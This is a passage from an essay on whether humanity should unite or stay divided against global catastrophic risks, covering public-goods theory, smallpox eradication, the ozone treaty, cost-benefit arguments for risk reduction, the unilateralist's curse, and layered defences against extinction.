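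Rivalry also produces weapons. The Manhattan Project, Lerner's favourite example of national drive, created one of the existential threats that he wants nations to deal with. The United States built the atomic bomb because it feared that Nazi Germany would build one first. The Soviet Union then raced to catch up, and by the mid-1980s the two countries had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads between them. Even in the space race, the rockets that put the first people into orbit were converted ballistic missiles.

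Having a rival does not always make a society more cooperative. Galor (2026), an economist at Brown University, argues that conflict reinforced cooperation in some societies but often made those without the cultural foundations for large-scale cooperation more divided and fragile.

### Selection between societies

Hanson instead wants rivals because they can replace a society that fails. In *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*, he imagines a person whose mood changes every month and who dies in any month when it turns suicidal. To reach 83, this person needs about a thousand safe months in a row. A world government would have a similar problem, because it might destroy itself on purpose or through a disastrous delusion. Even if the chance of this were one in a thousand each year, the government would have only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. When a power destroys itself in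 a sufficiently divided world, others tend to take over its place and resources.

A reader of the post objected that governments don't jump from one mood to another at random. In the United States, for example, a new mood has to last about four years to win a majority in Congress. Hanson also recognises that the suicide of a large enough power could destroy civilisation too. Another reader thought America and Russia already pose this danger and suggested that a world government could reduce the number of countries that do.

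Hanson later applied the same reasoning to culture in an essay for Quillette (2024), starting with companies. Half of new firms close within five years, and two in three attempts to change a firm's culture fail, so most firms eventually get worse. Yet firms today are more productive on average than those of past centuries, partly because the bad ones close and new ones copy the good ones. Hanson thinks species and societies improve in much the same way, more because whole units are replaced than because they change from within. If so, many small societies will improve faster than a few large ones.

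*Our Big Oops* says this process requires enough variety among cultures, and enough pressure on the bad ones, to keep up with changes in their circumstances and in their own norms. Three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures. When one went wrong, war, famine or disease could destroy it, and its neighbours would take its place. Nations have since absorbed these peasant cultures, and Hanson believes a single elite culture now dominates the nations. Cultures now rarely die, while the world economy doubles in less than twenty years. He expects "cultural drift", in which norms move away from whatever keeps a society going and nothing corrects them.

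Hanson's main evidence is that fertility has fallen below the replacement rate almost everywhere. He predicts that population will shrink, innovation will stall, and insular religious groups such as the Amish, who double in number about every twenty years, will take over in a few centuries. At that rate, 400,000 Amish would become 13 billion in three hundred years. But this assumes that very few of them leave, and that they would have just as many children if they had to provide their own hospitals and national defence, for which they now depend on the surrounding society.

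If one civilisation declined and another replaced it, the result would be terrible for many people but not an existential catastrophe. Hanson worries that unity could prevent that replacement. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he describes a capable world government that keeps its residents happy and stops any rival from arising while humanity dwindles towards extinction.

However, the world may be less uniform than Hanson believes. *Worldwide divergence of values* analysed surveys of about 406,000 people in 76 national cultures between 1981 and 2022. Countries grew further apart on 27 of the 40 values surveyed. They diverged most on tolerance and self-expression, especially between rich Western countries and the rest, although countries near each other became more similar. Elites may still be converging, which national averages could hide. But Hanson expects the masses to follow their elites,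 and many do not seem to have done so over these four decades.

Societies can also adapt without any of them dying out. *Cultural Evolution*, a paper from America's National Bureau of Economic Research, describes three forces in cultural change: selection, the adaptation of traits as one generation passes them to the next, and the spread of traits between societies. Closer connection ought to help the last of these. Hanson agrees that innovation in technology and business is faster than ever, but he thinks shared norms are much harder to change because anyone who departs from them alone suffers for it.

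Even if Hanson is right about drift, dividing the world again would have serious drawbacks. He admits that splitting it into many small, insular groups would be hard to enforce and would greatly slow innovation. Another possibility is what he calls deep multiculturalism, in which societies with radically different values trade peacefully. This would restore variety but not selection, because societies with bad norms could still survive. It might also be unpopular. When Hanson polled Twitter users about 12 kinds of diversity, they most wanted less diversity in fundamental values. In October 2026 he was still looking for ways to drive adaptation "besides mass death and fragmentation".

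Selection also favors whatever wins, which may not be good for people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that as machines become more competitive than humans at nearly everything, decision-makers will feel pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who resist will lose out to those who don't. Competition between societies would then make it harder for any of them to keep people in charge.

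Competition can also reduce variety. Tan (2026), in *The sterile society*, argues that competitors end up chasing the same simple measures of success, and that those who chase them most efficiently crowd out the rest, leaving less variety to draw on when conditions change. Tan writes about areas such as pop culture, academia and urban design, but military rivals copy each other too. The Soviet Union and the United States were enemies that traded very little, yet the first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed an American design that Soviet spies had stolen.

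## The case that incentives and procedures matter more than altruism

The United States and the Soviet Union were still rivals, copying each other's weapons, when they worked together to wipe out smallpox, because both wanted to be free of a disease that could return from any country that still had it. People who put incentives before altruism think countries will have to cooperate out of self-interest against most global dangers, because self-interest is much more common than love of humanity. They add that well-meaning people can do great harm if nothing stops them from acting on a mistake.

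### How contributions combine

Whether selfish countries will supply a global public good depends largely on how their contributions combine. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount everyone enjoys is the sum of the contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985) also considered goods for which it is the smallest contribution or the largest. *Why Cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) introduced mutual restraint as a further category.

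| Kind of good | Amount supplied | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Best-shot | X = max(x₁, …, xₙ) | Deflecting an asteroid |
| Weakest-link | X = min(x₁, …, xₙ) | Eradicating a disease |
| Aggregate-effort | X = x₁ + … + xₙ | Protecting the ozone layer, limiting climate change |
| Mutual restraint | X = r₁ × … × rₙ, where rᵢ is 1 if country i refrains and 0 if it acts | Not using nuclear weapons |

One country can defend everybody against asteroids. Suppose a defence costs 20 and is worth 30 to the United States. The United States will come out 10 ahead even if it pays for everything, so it has reason to protect the rest of the world even if it doesn't care about other countries. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's book in *Book Review*, gives satellite navigation as a less dramatic example.

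If China would also gain 30, each country would rather let the other pay, because it would then be 30 ahead instead of 10. If they can't agree and each decides at random, the only equilibrium is for each to build with a probability of one third, because neither can then do better by changing its odds. The chance that nobody builds is then (2/3)², or about 44%. With three such countries, it rises to about 54%. The countries could solve this problem by meeting to agree on who should pay, even if they didn't care about each other.

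Selfish countries are more likely to cooperate on a weakest-link good. In the earlier example of ten parties, each payment of 5 gave 1 to everybody, and nobody paid without considerable altruism. Suppose instead that everyone receives 10 if all ten pay and nothing if anyone refuses. If the other nine are paying, a country gains 5 by joining them and nothing by refusing, so it will pay even if it cares only about itself. The same logic may explain some of the unselfishness that people show in disasters. If every household has to hold its own stretch of a river bank, anyone who leaves will be flooded along with the neighbours.

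However, a country that pays when another refuses loses its 5, so paying is worthwhile only if there is a better than even chance that all nine others will pay. If they decide independently, each must be about 93% likely to pay. *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) found in experiments that uncertainty about how much the group needed was especially harmful with weakest-link goods, because nobody could make up for a person who gave too little.

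Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the theory's predictions about free riding, or enjoying a good while leaving others to provide it. As predicted, players free rode least with weakest-link goods and most with best-shot goods. But the players moved in turn, which probably made it easier for them to trust each other than it is for governments that have to decide at the same time.

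### How the world got rid of smallpox

In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that the World Health Organization eradicate smallpox. The Soviet Union had recently returned to the organization after years away, and it offered 25 million doses of vaccine. D. A. Henderson, the American doctor who later ran the programme, recalls in *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (Henderson and Klepac, 2013) that Zhdanov quoted Thomas Jefferson in support. Other countries were pleased to have the Soviets back and approved the plan by acclamation a year later.

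They then gave it almost no money. The Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox* puts the cost of vaccinating everyone in the affected countries at about $98 million. Actual spending in the early 1960s was around $500,000 a year. For several years, only a medical officer and a secretary worked on the programme full-time at headquarters.

America became involved partly by luck. In 1965 President Johnson wanted a project to mark International Cooperation Year, and officials were considering measles vaccination in Africa. Henderson thought this was a bad idea because measles vaccine cost $1.75 a dose, and African governments would never be able to continue the vaccinations once the Americans left. Smallpox vaccine cost one or two cents. He and his colleagues proposed tackling both diseases in 18 countries for $35 million, five times what the aid agency had expected to spend, and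 to their surprise Johnson agreed.

In 1966, when smallpox was killing between 1.5 and 2 million people a year, the World Health Assembly spent three days debating a ten-year plan to eradicate it. The plan required $2.4 million a year from the World Health Organization's budget. It passed with 60 votes, two more than it needed.

The vote was strangely close, given how much money rich countries stood to save. In 1968, the United States spent $92.8 million on vaccinating its own people against smallpox, and nine of them died of complications. International donors spent $98 million on the whole campaign from 1967 to 1979. According to the Center for Global Development, the United States saves as much every 26 days as it contributed in total. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007) estimates that the benefits to the world were more than 400 times the cost, but concludes that eradication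 "very nearly failed".

Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance* gives Barrett's two explanations for why smallpox eradication was hard to fund: each rich country expected another to pay, and no strong lobby pressed governments to act. Every country had to eliminate the disease, but the money could come from anywhere, so funding suffered from the free riding common with best-shot goods, which one country can provide for all.

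The smallpox campaign was resourceful. In 1967 perhaps 80% or more of the vaccine was seriously substandard, and the programme had to teach laboratories how to make it properly. A new forked needle needed only a quarter of the normal dose, and anyone could learn to use it in 15 minutes. Teams increasingly searched for cases and vaccinated the people around them, which was quicker than vaccinating everybody. In Indonesia they showed schoolchildren a picture of the rash and asked who had it, and Henderson found that children between 8 and 12 knew almost everything that happened in their village.

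Smallpox was endemic in 31 countries in 1967 and five in 1973. Health workers found the last natural case in Merka, Somalia, on 26 October 1977, and the World Health Assembly declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980. The affected countries had spent about $200 million, twice as much as the donors.

The last countries with a disease may have little reason of their own to eliminate it. The New Republic's *Disease Eradication and the Role of International Organizations* reports Barrett's point that the last country frees the whole world from the disease but considers only the benefit to itself. *Towards the endgame and beyond* notes that in Ethiopia the remaining smallpox was mild and famine was a much bigger problem. Suppose one of the ten countries in the example values success at only 3. It won't pay 5, but the other nine can cover the missing 2 for less than a quarter of a unit each, which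 is clearly in their own interest, whatever they think of its people.

Smallpox was also an unusually easy target. No animals carried it, its rash was obvious, and a single vaccination protected people for years. Polio eradication is a weakest-link problem too, but by 2019 it had cost $17 billion, according to *Reply to*, a defence of the campaign against Guinea worm disease, and was still unfinished. Good incentives therefore can't explain all of the success with smallpox.

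### The ozone layer and the climate

Aggregate-effort goods, like the one in the original ten-party example, are harder to supply. *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe* (Barrett, 2016) identifies circumstances in which rational players will make a catastrophe certain even though all of them would be better off avoiding it. The treaty that protects the ozone layer shows that countries can sometimes change those circumstances.

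In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and every country has since ratified it.

Following Barrett, Anomaly gives much of the credit to trade sanctions. Once enough countries had signed, members could penalise those that refused to join or comply. In the earlier example, ten parties each pay 5 and get 1 back from their own payment, so joining costs a country a net 4. If each member's boycott costs an outsider 1 and costs the member nothing, a country is better off inside the treaty once more than four others have joined. Five members are therefore enough to bring in everyone else, but if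 there are only three, each gains by leaving and the treaty collapses.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) find in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that linking trade to a global public good produces, at best, a coordination game, in which each country wants to do what it expects the others to do. The countries may all cooperate or all stay out.

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, limited the emissions of only 38 wealthy countries. More than 150 others could benefit without cutting anything, and the wealthy countries had no assurance that their cuts would be enough. Barrett blames the treaty's design. Anomaly replies that this leaves out why governments designed it so differently from the treaty on CFCs. CFCs had cheap, effective substitutes, while clean energy was expensive when he wrote in 2009. In the ten-party example, if each contribution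 cost 15 instead of 5, even a boycott by all nine others would not persuade a country to join. Solar power has become far cheaper since then, which makes a climate treaty with sanctions more plausible than it was in 1997.

MyJoyOnline's *Ozone layer recovery on track to prevent a 0.5C increase* reports that countries have phased out nearly 99% of the banned ozone-depleting substances. The ozone layer is expected to recover to 1980 levels in about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 everywhere else, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

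Those dates may slip. The protocol exempts chemicals that factories use to make other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) finds that these emissions are delaying the recovery. Together with space debris, they could delay it by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Sanctions gave companies no reason to stop the leaks, because the treaty allowed them.

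### Restraint without goodwill

Nuclear peace requires countries to refrain from something, and one failure is enough to ruin it. Selfish governments can still have good reason for restraint. Suppose that a surprise attack would gain a country 5 and that retaliation would cost it 100. If p is the chance of retaliation, attacking pays only when

5 − 100p > 0, that is, when p < 5%.

A government that hates its rival will therefore leave it alone as long as it thinks the chance of retaliation is above 5%. But a leader who mistakenly puts the chance at 4% will attack, and one who believes a false alarm may strike a country that has done nothing. Leaders also gain from appearing willing to take risks. Deterrence doesn't protect against people who don't mind dying.

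Smallpox is now also a problem of restraint, because countries stopped vaccinating once the disease was gone and people depend on nobody releasing the virus. *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* recounts that the World Health Assembly resolved in 1996 that laboratories should destroy their remaining stocks, with a 1999 deadline. The United States and Russia still have theirs. The Soviet Union, which first proposed eradication, also built a weapons programme that could produce tons of smallpox. Self-interest gave countries a good reason to eradicate the disease, but eradication made the virus a more effective weapon because fewer people were immune.

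### Paying for safety out of self-interest

Governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if they care only about their own living citizens, according to Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. For the next hundred years they use Ord's estimates of a 10% risk from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is

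0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 0.83,

which leaves a 17% risk for the century, or about 1.85% per decade. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley propose precautions for the United States, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new germs, measures against nuclear war, and AI safety research. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That reduction would save 181,500 American lives on average.

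To put a price on this, they use the value of a statistical life, which officials calculate from how much people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. The lowest figure used by America's Department of Transportation is about $7 million. Shulman and Thornley also discount the benefit by 7% a year for ten years, because it lies in the future:

181,500 × $7 million ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion.

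About 80% of this, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the programme is worth its cost to them alone. Under less cautious assumptions, including a 0.5 percentage point reduction in risk, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. Actual spending is far smaller. The United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, and Shulman and Thornley put spending on catastrophic risks from AI at less than $100 million a year.

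The least well-supported number in the calculation is the reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which is a judgment, not a measurement. If only living Americans count, the cautious version breaks even at slightly under 0.08 points, which leaves little room for error. Shulman and Thornley also treat all of Ord's 10% estimate for AI as a risk of mass death, although an AI takeover could be an existential catastrophe without killing most people.

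Their case on pandemics is stronger. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and a pandemic of that size seems to occur about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of another by 0.2 percentage points would be worth up to $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic measures would cost.

Cooperation makes more precautions worthwhile. On the cautious figures, a measure that cost $1 trillion and reduced the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but several countries could share the cost and each gain more than it paid.

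Shulman and Thornley also think that a government following this method would reduce existential risk almost as much as one devoted to the distant future, because precautions overlap. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered germ spreads and a 10% chance that, if it does, it causes an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance and early detection would halve the second, so either alone would remove half a percentage point. Once a government has adopted one, adding the other removes only a quarter of a point. The cheapest precautions remove much of the risk, which leaves less for the very expensive ones to reduce.

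Baum (2015), in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, reaches a similar conclusion after surveying eight kinds of threat, from pandemics to encounters with extraterrestrials. He agrees that the far future matters enormously but doubts that this will motivate most people. In one study, people discounted lives saved a hundred years later by 8% a year, which makes one life today worth about 2,200 lives then.

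Almost all the catastrophes Baum considers could happen soon enough to worry people alive now. Many precautions also have other benefits. Energy-efficient buildings save money, eating less meat can improve health, and a public health system that could contain a terrible pandemic would help with ordinary ones too. Baum concludes that people could probably reduce a large majority of the total risk without appealing to the far future. He bases this on a list of possible measures and doesn't estimate how much risk each would remove, so "large majority" is an informed guess.

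### What is left for altruism

The most costly precautions are much harder to justify by self-interest. Baum mentions permanently quarantining island countries, giving up dangerous technologies altogether, and drilling around supervolcanoes to let out the heat.

A more practical example is a refuge, a community isolated and self-sufficient enough to survive a catastrophe elsewhere. It would save very few of the people now alive, but those few could rebuild civilisation. The people who would benefit most don't exist yet and can't pay for it. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments count what citizens are willing to pay for such projects on moral grounds. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges and similar projects.

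People may be open to persuasion. In a survey Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of respondents judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The figure rose to 50% when the researchers asked respondents to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked respondents to suppose future life would be much better than life today.

Altruism also matters when a poor country is the weakest link. Rich countries helped pay for smallpox eradication because they feared smallpox, but they have nothing to fear from Guinea worm, a parasite people catch by drinking dirty water. In 1986, Uganda and five other affected countries introduced the resolution to eliminate it. The campaign cost $500 million over its first 35 years, and its donors got very little for themselves.

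Barrett suggests that every country has an interest in the stability of the others, since a failed state can ruin a project that requires every country's participation. This is a good but narrow reason to help, because a donor concerned only about infectious disease will fund a laboratory but not famine relief.

Finally, somebody has to campaign for sensible policies. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that although many people would benefit from a safer world, few have a selfish reason to work for one, because campaigners bear much of the burden and receive a tiny share of the benefit. Smallpox eradication had no strong lobby and nearly failed for lack of money. So even a policy that would suit selfish voters perfectly may need some altruists to get it started. This still requires much less altruism than Persson and Savulescu call for, since a few thousand dedicated people might be enough.

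### When everyone means well

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that the unilateralist's curse would remain even if everyone who could affect the world wanted only what was best for it, because one mistaken party could still act alone.

Say that an act has a true value of V to the world. Nobody knows V. Each party makes its own estimate, which equals V plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If N parties judge independently and F(z) is the chance that an error is below z, the chance that at least one of them acts is

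1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

Suppose that V is −1, so that the act is harmful, and that errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One party alone will act only if its error is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time. With five parties, the chance that at least one acts is

1 − 0.84⁵ ≈ 0.58, or 58%.

A majority vote among the same five would approve the act only 3% of the time. If the act were worth +1, the majority would still approve it 97% of the time.

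Making the five more altruistic would not help, because they already count everyone's interests fully. In practice, more altruism could make things worse, since a selfish person is less likely to go to any trouble for strangers.

When any one party can act alone, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic. The same thing happens at auctions. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner may well have paid too much, because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

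In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, as many people could have done before him. He thought a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Austin also wanted something to hunt, so his motives weren't purely altruistic. In a more worrying hypothetical case, twenty countries are able to cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide that it is too risky, but the twentieth does it anyway. A country's ability to act alone is reassuring if an asteroid needs deflecting, but alarming when the action would change everyone's climate.

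The curse also works in reverse when any party can block an action. If an act is worth +1 and each of the five has a veto, somebody will wrongly block it 58% of the time. Treaties that every signatory must ratify have this problem, and so does the United Nations Security Council, although its permanent members often use their vetoes for selfish reasons. Requiring several authorities to agree before anyone launches a nuclear weapon makes sense because doing nothing is usually safe, but the same requirement would be a bad way to decide whether to stop an asteroid.

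### Deferring to the group, and deferring too much

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people facing the unilateralist's curse should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel it out.

People who disagree can begin by sharing their evidence and reasoning. This may settle the matter, but informed people often still disagree, and sometimes the information itself is dangerous. For example, scientists who have accidentally created a deadly virus can't safely ask the whole world whether to publish how to make it.

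Parties who can't talk can each demand stronger evidence before acting. In a version of the model where beneficial and harmful acts are equally common, each of two parties should act only if its estimate of the act's value is above 0.54. With four parties, each should act only if its estimate is above 1. Sensible bidders avoid overpaying at auctions in the same way. This approach requires some idea how many others face the same choice, and most people are not very good at such calculations.

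The last approach is to "comply in action, defy in thought", or keep your own opinion but let the group decide. Almost any rule will help. If only the tallest of the five may act, the chance of the harmful act falls from 58% to 16%. Following the law or holding a vote is more sensible, and someone who can't hold a vote can try to imagine how it would go. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research that combined DNA from different organisms. They waited until a February 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, which produced guidelines for doing it safely.

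National laws can't solve the problem between nations, because the most permissive country will allow what the others forbid. It is also unclear who should vote. If three countries could cool the planet and two were in favour, a vote among the three would ignore billions of people who might be against it. And it is hard to see why a country should get a vote if it intended to go ahead whatever the result.

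Voting also works only if people make different mistakes. If all five parties rely on the same study, they will all be wrong whenever that study is wrong, and the harmful act will go ahead 16% of the time under either the vote or the free-for-all. A vote would not have helped much in 1954, when American scientists shared a mistaken estimate of their hydrogen bomb's power.

Too much deference can also do harm. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless America's position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret, so the principle of conformity seems to imply that Ellsberg should have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues reply that a fair vote might have included the public. They also suspect that people are more likely to remember mavericks who were right than those who were wrong.

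They concede that acting alone may have done more good than harm over history, because scholars used to be far too obedient to authority and the curse counteracted this. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum reply, goes further and defends unilateral action in general. Nobody has counted enough cases to settle the matter, but the model shows how caution can prevent a beneficial act. A scientist might wrongly believe that three others could do the same thing, and therefore act only if the estimated benefit is above 1. If the act is really worth 1, the chance that it happens falls from 84% to 50%, and nobody else can do it instead.

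## Which kinds of risk call for unity and which for division

A country's freedom to act alone is useful against an asteroid but dangerous if the country uses it to cool the planet. People who take the fourth view think the value of unity likewise depends on the risk, and that humanity should unite against some risks and stay divided in the face of others.

Ben Harack's *Cooperate or perish* (Vision of Earth) uses economists' categories of public goods to sort existential risks by whether one country, many countries or all countries must act. He fears that several major new technologies will require every country to cooperate.

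But Harack deals only with preventing disasters. The main argument for division concerns whether a disaster can reach everyone once it has started.

### Three layers of defence

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) is about extinction in general, not unity, but it covers the whole course of a disaster. A catastrophe must get past three layers of defence to kill everyone. Prevention stops it from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from causing extinction. The paper classifies each risk by how it starts, how it grows, and how it reaches the last survivors.

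| Stage | Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Natural | Nobody causes it | A large asteroid |
| | Unseen | A few people cause harm they did not foresee | A new kind of physics experiment |
| | Accident | A few people cause harm they foresaw but did not intend | A germ escaping from a laboratory |
| | Malicious | A few people cause harm on purpose | Terrorists releasing a virus |
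| | Latent | Many people cause harm without knowing it | Asbestos, on a much smaller scale |
| | Commons | Many people knowingly cause harm for their own benefit | Burning fossil fuels |
| | Conflict | Many people harm others on purpose | War |
| Scaling | Large | The damage is global before anyone can react | A large asteroid |
| | Leverage | The damage grows in a few huge steps | A nuclear launch |
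| | Cascading | The damage grows in many smaller steps | An epidemic |
| Endgame | Ubiquity | It reaches everywhere people could live | A deadly burst of gamma rays from space |
| | Vector | People carry it with them | A virus with a long incubation period |
| | Agency | Someone sets out to reach every survivor | A group that wants humanity dead |
| | Habitat | The Earth can no longer support people | Dust that stops crops growing for years |
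| | Capability | Survivors permanently lose an ability they need | A collapse without recovery |

"A few people" means up to roughly a hundred thousand or a million. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think most plausible risks require either far fewer or far more people than that, something like a single company or military unit, or the population of a major power.

Two nuclear wars can belong to different classes. One might begin when a faulty warning system leads a government to believe it is under attack, and end with smoke blocking out the sun until nobody can grow food. This is an accident with a habitat endgame. Another might begin as a conventional war between proxies and destroy so much that civilisation never recovers. The survivors' descendants might die out in a later disaster that an advanced society could easily have avoided. This is a conflict with a capability endgame. Better radar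 might prevent the first war, but it would do very little to prevent the second.

### Multiplying the chances

Let c be the chance that a risk causes a catastrophe, g the chance that this catastrophe becomes global, and e the chance that the global catastrophe causes extinction. The chance of extinction is then

p = c · g · e.

Take an engineered pandemic, with invented numbers: c is 0.1, g is 0.3 and e is 0.01. So

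p = 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.0003,

or 3 in 10,000. Now suppose that the countries of the world merge into one closely connected society. A single government can inspect every laboratory, which halves c to 0.05. But hardly anyone lives apart from everyone else any more, so e rises to 0.05:

p = 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.00075.

Merging has made extinction two and a half times as likely, but it has also cut the chance of a global catastrophe (c × g) from 3% to 1.5%. Most people now alive are therefore safer in one sense, and they might well feel safer.

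If the countries had agreed on the same inspections but kept their isolated communities, the result would have been

p = 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.00015,

half the original risk. Joint decisions made the world safer in both cases, and what made the merged world more dangerous was its closer connection.

Because the three factors multiply, halving any one halves p. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise people to ask which factor they can halve the most times with their money, rather than which they can cut by the most percentage points. Similarly, a merger that halves c is worthwhile only if it less than doubles g × e. If a germ is so deadly that e is already 0.6, merging could raise e to 1 at most, and extinction would still become less likely. So isolation matters most against disasters that isolated people would probably survive.

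A probability close to 100% is usually hard to halve. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the damage will almost certainly be global, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend nothing on trying to contain it and put the money into deflection and food supplies. For most other risks, prevention, response and resilience can all help. The cheapest improvements to any one of them soon run out, so they recommend dividing a large budget among all three.

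### Asteroids, volcanoes and natural pandemics

Preventing an asteroid impact means finding the asteroid early and pushing it aside. NASA's DART spacecraft has already moved the asteroid Dimorphos by crashing into it, and ESA's *Watch live* announced in November 2026 that Europe's Hera spacecraft had arrived there to inspect the results. Observations in January 2025 showed a small chance that another asteroid, 2024 YR4, would hit the Earth in December 2032, according to The Space Review's *An asteroid's threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* (2025). Later observations all but ruled this out. NASA plans to launch a new telescope as soon as autumn 2027 to find such objects.

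One rich country can pay for asteroid defence out of self-interest, but it may still need other countries' consent. Legal experts consulted by SMPAG (2021), the group in which space agencies plan for asteroid threats, concluded that no country has a duty to help others in any particular way. A push too weak to make the asteroid miss Earth might move the point of impact from one country to another. The country that launched the mission would then ordinarily have to pay for the damage, however careful it had been.

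A nuclear explosion might be the only way to move a large asteroid at short notice, but a 1963 treaty forbids nuclear explosions in space, whatever their purpose. The experts thought that a country might be excused if it had no other way to prevent a catastrophe. The United Nations Security Council could also authorise the explosion, unless a permanent member vetoed it. SMPAG decides by consensus, and the Outer Space Institute points out that a single member could therefore interfere with its recommendations. Asteroid defence benefits from joint planning, but a veto could stop countries from preventing a deadly impact.

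After an impact, survival would depend mostly on food. Borders cannot keep out dust that darkens the whole sky, so a community would need large stores of food or a way to produce it without sunlight.

The same is true of a supervolcano, except that nobody knows how to prevent an eruption. Much smaller eruptions have caused hunger far away. After Tambora erupted in Indonesia in 1815, snow fell in New England the following June and harvests failed across much of western Europe. A government has good reason to store food for its own people, but poor countries may be unable to afford enough, and rich countries have a weaker selfish reason to feed them.

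Some volcanic danger comes from where people have put factories and transport routes. Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, describe research that mapped active volcanoes alongside important factories and transport routes. So many volcanoes, factories and routes lie close together in a few places that even a modest eruption could do harm worldwide. Companies could reduce this danger by spreading out their factories, without countries becoming less friendly to their neighbours.

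A natural pandemic grows in many steps, which gives people time to respond if they start early. If cases double every five days, acting 20 days sooner means facing one sixteenth as many cases. Governments therefore need to report outbreaks promptly, but they may suffer for doing so. When South African scientists announced the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in November 2021, many countries banned flights from southern Africa within days. Governments could encourage honesty by agreeing in advance to compensate countries that report.

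Travel also gives a disease more ways to spread. The number of air passengers rose from 2 billion a year in 2000 to 4 billion in 2019 (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025, *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*). To cause extinction, the disease would have to reach even submarine crews and isolated peoples. The best arrangement for a pandemic is therefore to share information freely, be able to stop travel, and leave some communities largely alone. Countries can fund most of this out of self-interest, since a rich country gains from detecting an outbreak in a poor one.

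### Engineered germs and nuclear war

Response and resilience work in much the same way against an engineered germ, but prevention is very different. Every country has to supervise its own laboratories, and the right kind of supervision depends on whether the danger is an accident or an attack. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest making organisations insure against the damage they might cause. This would give careless laboratories a financial reason to improve, but it would not prevent attacks, because terrorists will not buy insurance.

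Expecting blame makes people more careful, but it also gives them a reason to hide their mistakes. After its anthrax leak in 1979, the Soviet Union attributed the deaths to contaminated meat. International inspectors with access to every country could make such concealment harder, which is a good reason for countries to make decisions about laboratory safety jointly.

An attacker might choose a germ with a long incubation period, so that it would spread widely before anyone fell ill. Response plans also have to remain usable during the disaster. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn against storing the plan for a power cut on a computer. A country that imports all its protective masks may run out when every other country wants them too. Isolated communities provide good protection, unless the attackers hunt for survivors. Many scattered refuges would then be safer than one well-known refuge,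 which would be an obvious target.

Very few people make the crucial decisions in a nuclear war. FJehn (2026), in *Who shapes global risk?*, observes that his neighbours have no influence over whether India and Pakistan fight one. More global altruism would help most if it reached the leaders of nuclear powers and the officers who advise them. A kinder public might do little to reduce the risk unless it changed whom people put in charge.

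A handful of people can launch thousands of nuclear weapons on a single order. This leaves few opportunities to intervene, but one successful intervention could prevent most of the damage. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The two governments set up a direct line the following year, although they were still enemies and had little affection for each other.

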